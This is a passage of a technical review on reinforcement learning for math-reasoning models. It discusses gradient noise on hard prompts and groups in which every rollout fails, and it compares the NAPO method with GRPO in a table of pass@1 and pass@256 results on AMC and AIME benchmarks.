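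Noise also affects measurements of interference, because hard prompts provide few correct rollouts for estimating a gradient. In the same study, gradients from easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as gradients from "unlearnable" prompts. The ratio fell to 1.5 when every prompt had the same number of correct rollouts. Random error pulls these similarities toward zero, so it would not by itself explain the negative agreement scores that Barakat and colleagues found.

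### Prompts with no successes

Weighting cannot help a group in which every rollout fails, because its advantages are all zero. At a solve rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight rollouts.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a policy is about to solve a prompt for the first time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and compared failed rollouts on prompts it later solved with those on prompts it didn't. Before a first success, the policy tended to be more uncertain near the start of its failed rollouts. They measured this by taking the exponential of the entropy at each token and dividing its average over the first 20% of the rollout by its average over the whole rollout.

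The two groups of failures overlap, so this measure shows a tendency but doesn't reliably predict the result for a single prompt. Some first successes are also luck. A prompt with a constant solve rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, the number of attempts Zhu and colleagues used to decide whether a prompt was solved.

They also continued training from one checkpoint in two runs that differed only in random sampling. The run with more early uncertainty gained 120 newly solved training prompts but lost 116 previously solved ones, for a net gain of 4. The other gained 118 and lost 103, for a net gain of 15.

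The method NAPO adds a training signal to groups where every response fails. It gives each failure an advantage between 0 and −1, with the strongest penalty for the failure whose early uncertainty is highest relative to the rest of the response. The reasoning is that a policy that is uncertain early on still has plausible alternatives, so discouraging one approach can move it to another. Each cell below gives pass@1 / pass@256.

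| Test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | NAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 28.5 / 100.0 | 73.5 / 97.5 | 71.4 / 97.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.6 / 73.3 | 28.3 / 70.0 | 29.9 / 80.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.1 / 40.0 | 13.5 / 46.7 | 12.2 / 53.3 |
| Math-Beyond | 4.3 / 39.8 | 13.4 / 33.7 | 13.5 / 35.9 |

With 256 attempts per problem, NAPO solved three more problems than GRPO on one AIME and two more on the other. On Math-Beyond, it recovered only part of the coverage that GRPO had lost. Giving every failure the same penalty of −0.1 did much worse than NAPO, so varying the penalty seems to matter. Results on a Llama model were mixed, and NAPO scored lower than GRPO on the 2025 AIME.

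Other remedies, such as the hints in Kim and Barke's experiment, try to produce a success instead of learning from failures alone. Sampling new endings, as Qian and colleagues do, could also help, because a group with no correct rollout would still produce an update if some of its new endings were correct. But they removed prompts with a pass rate of zero before training, so they did not test this on the hardest prompts.
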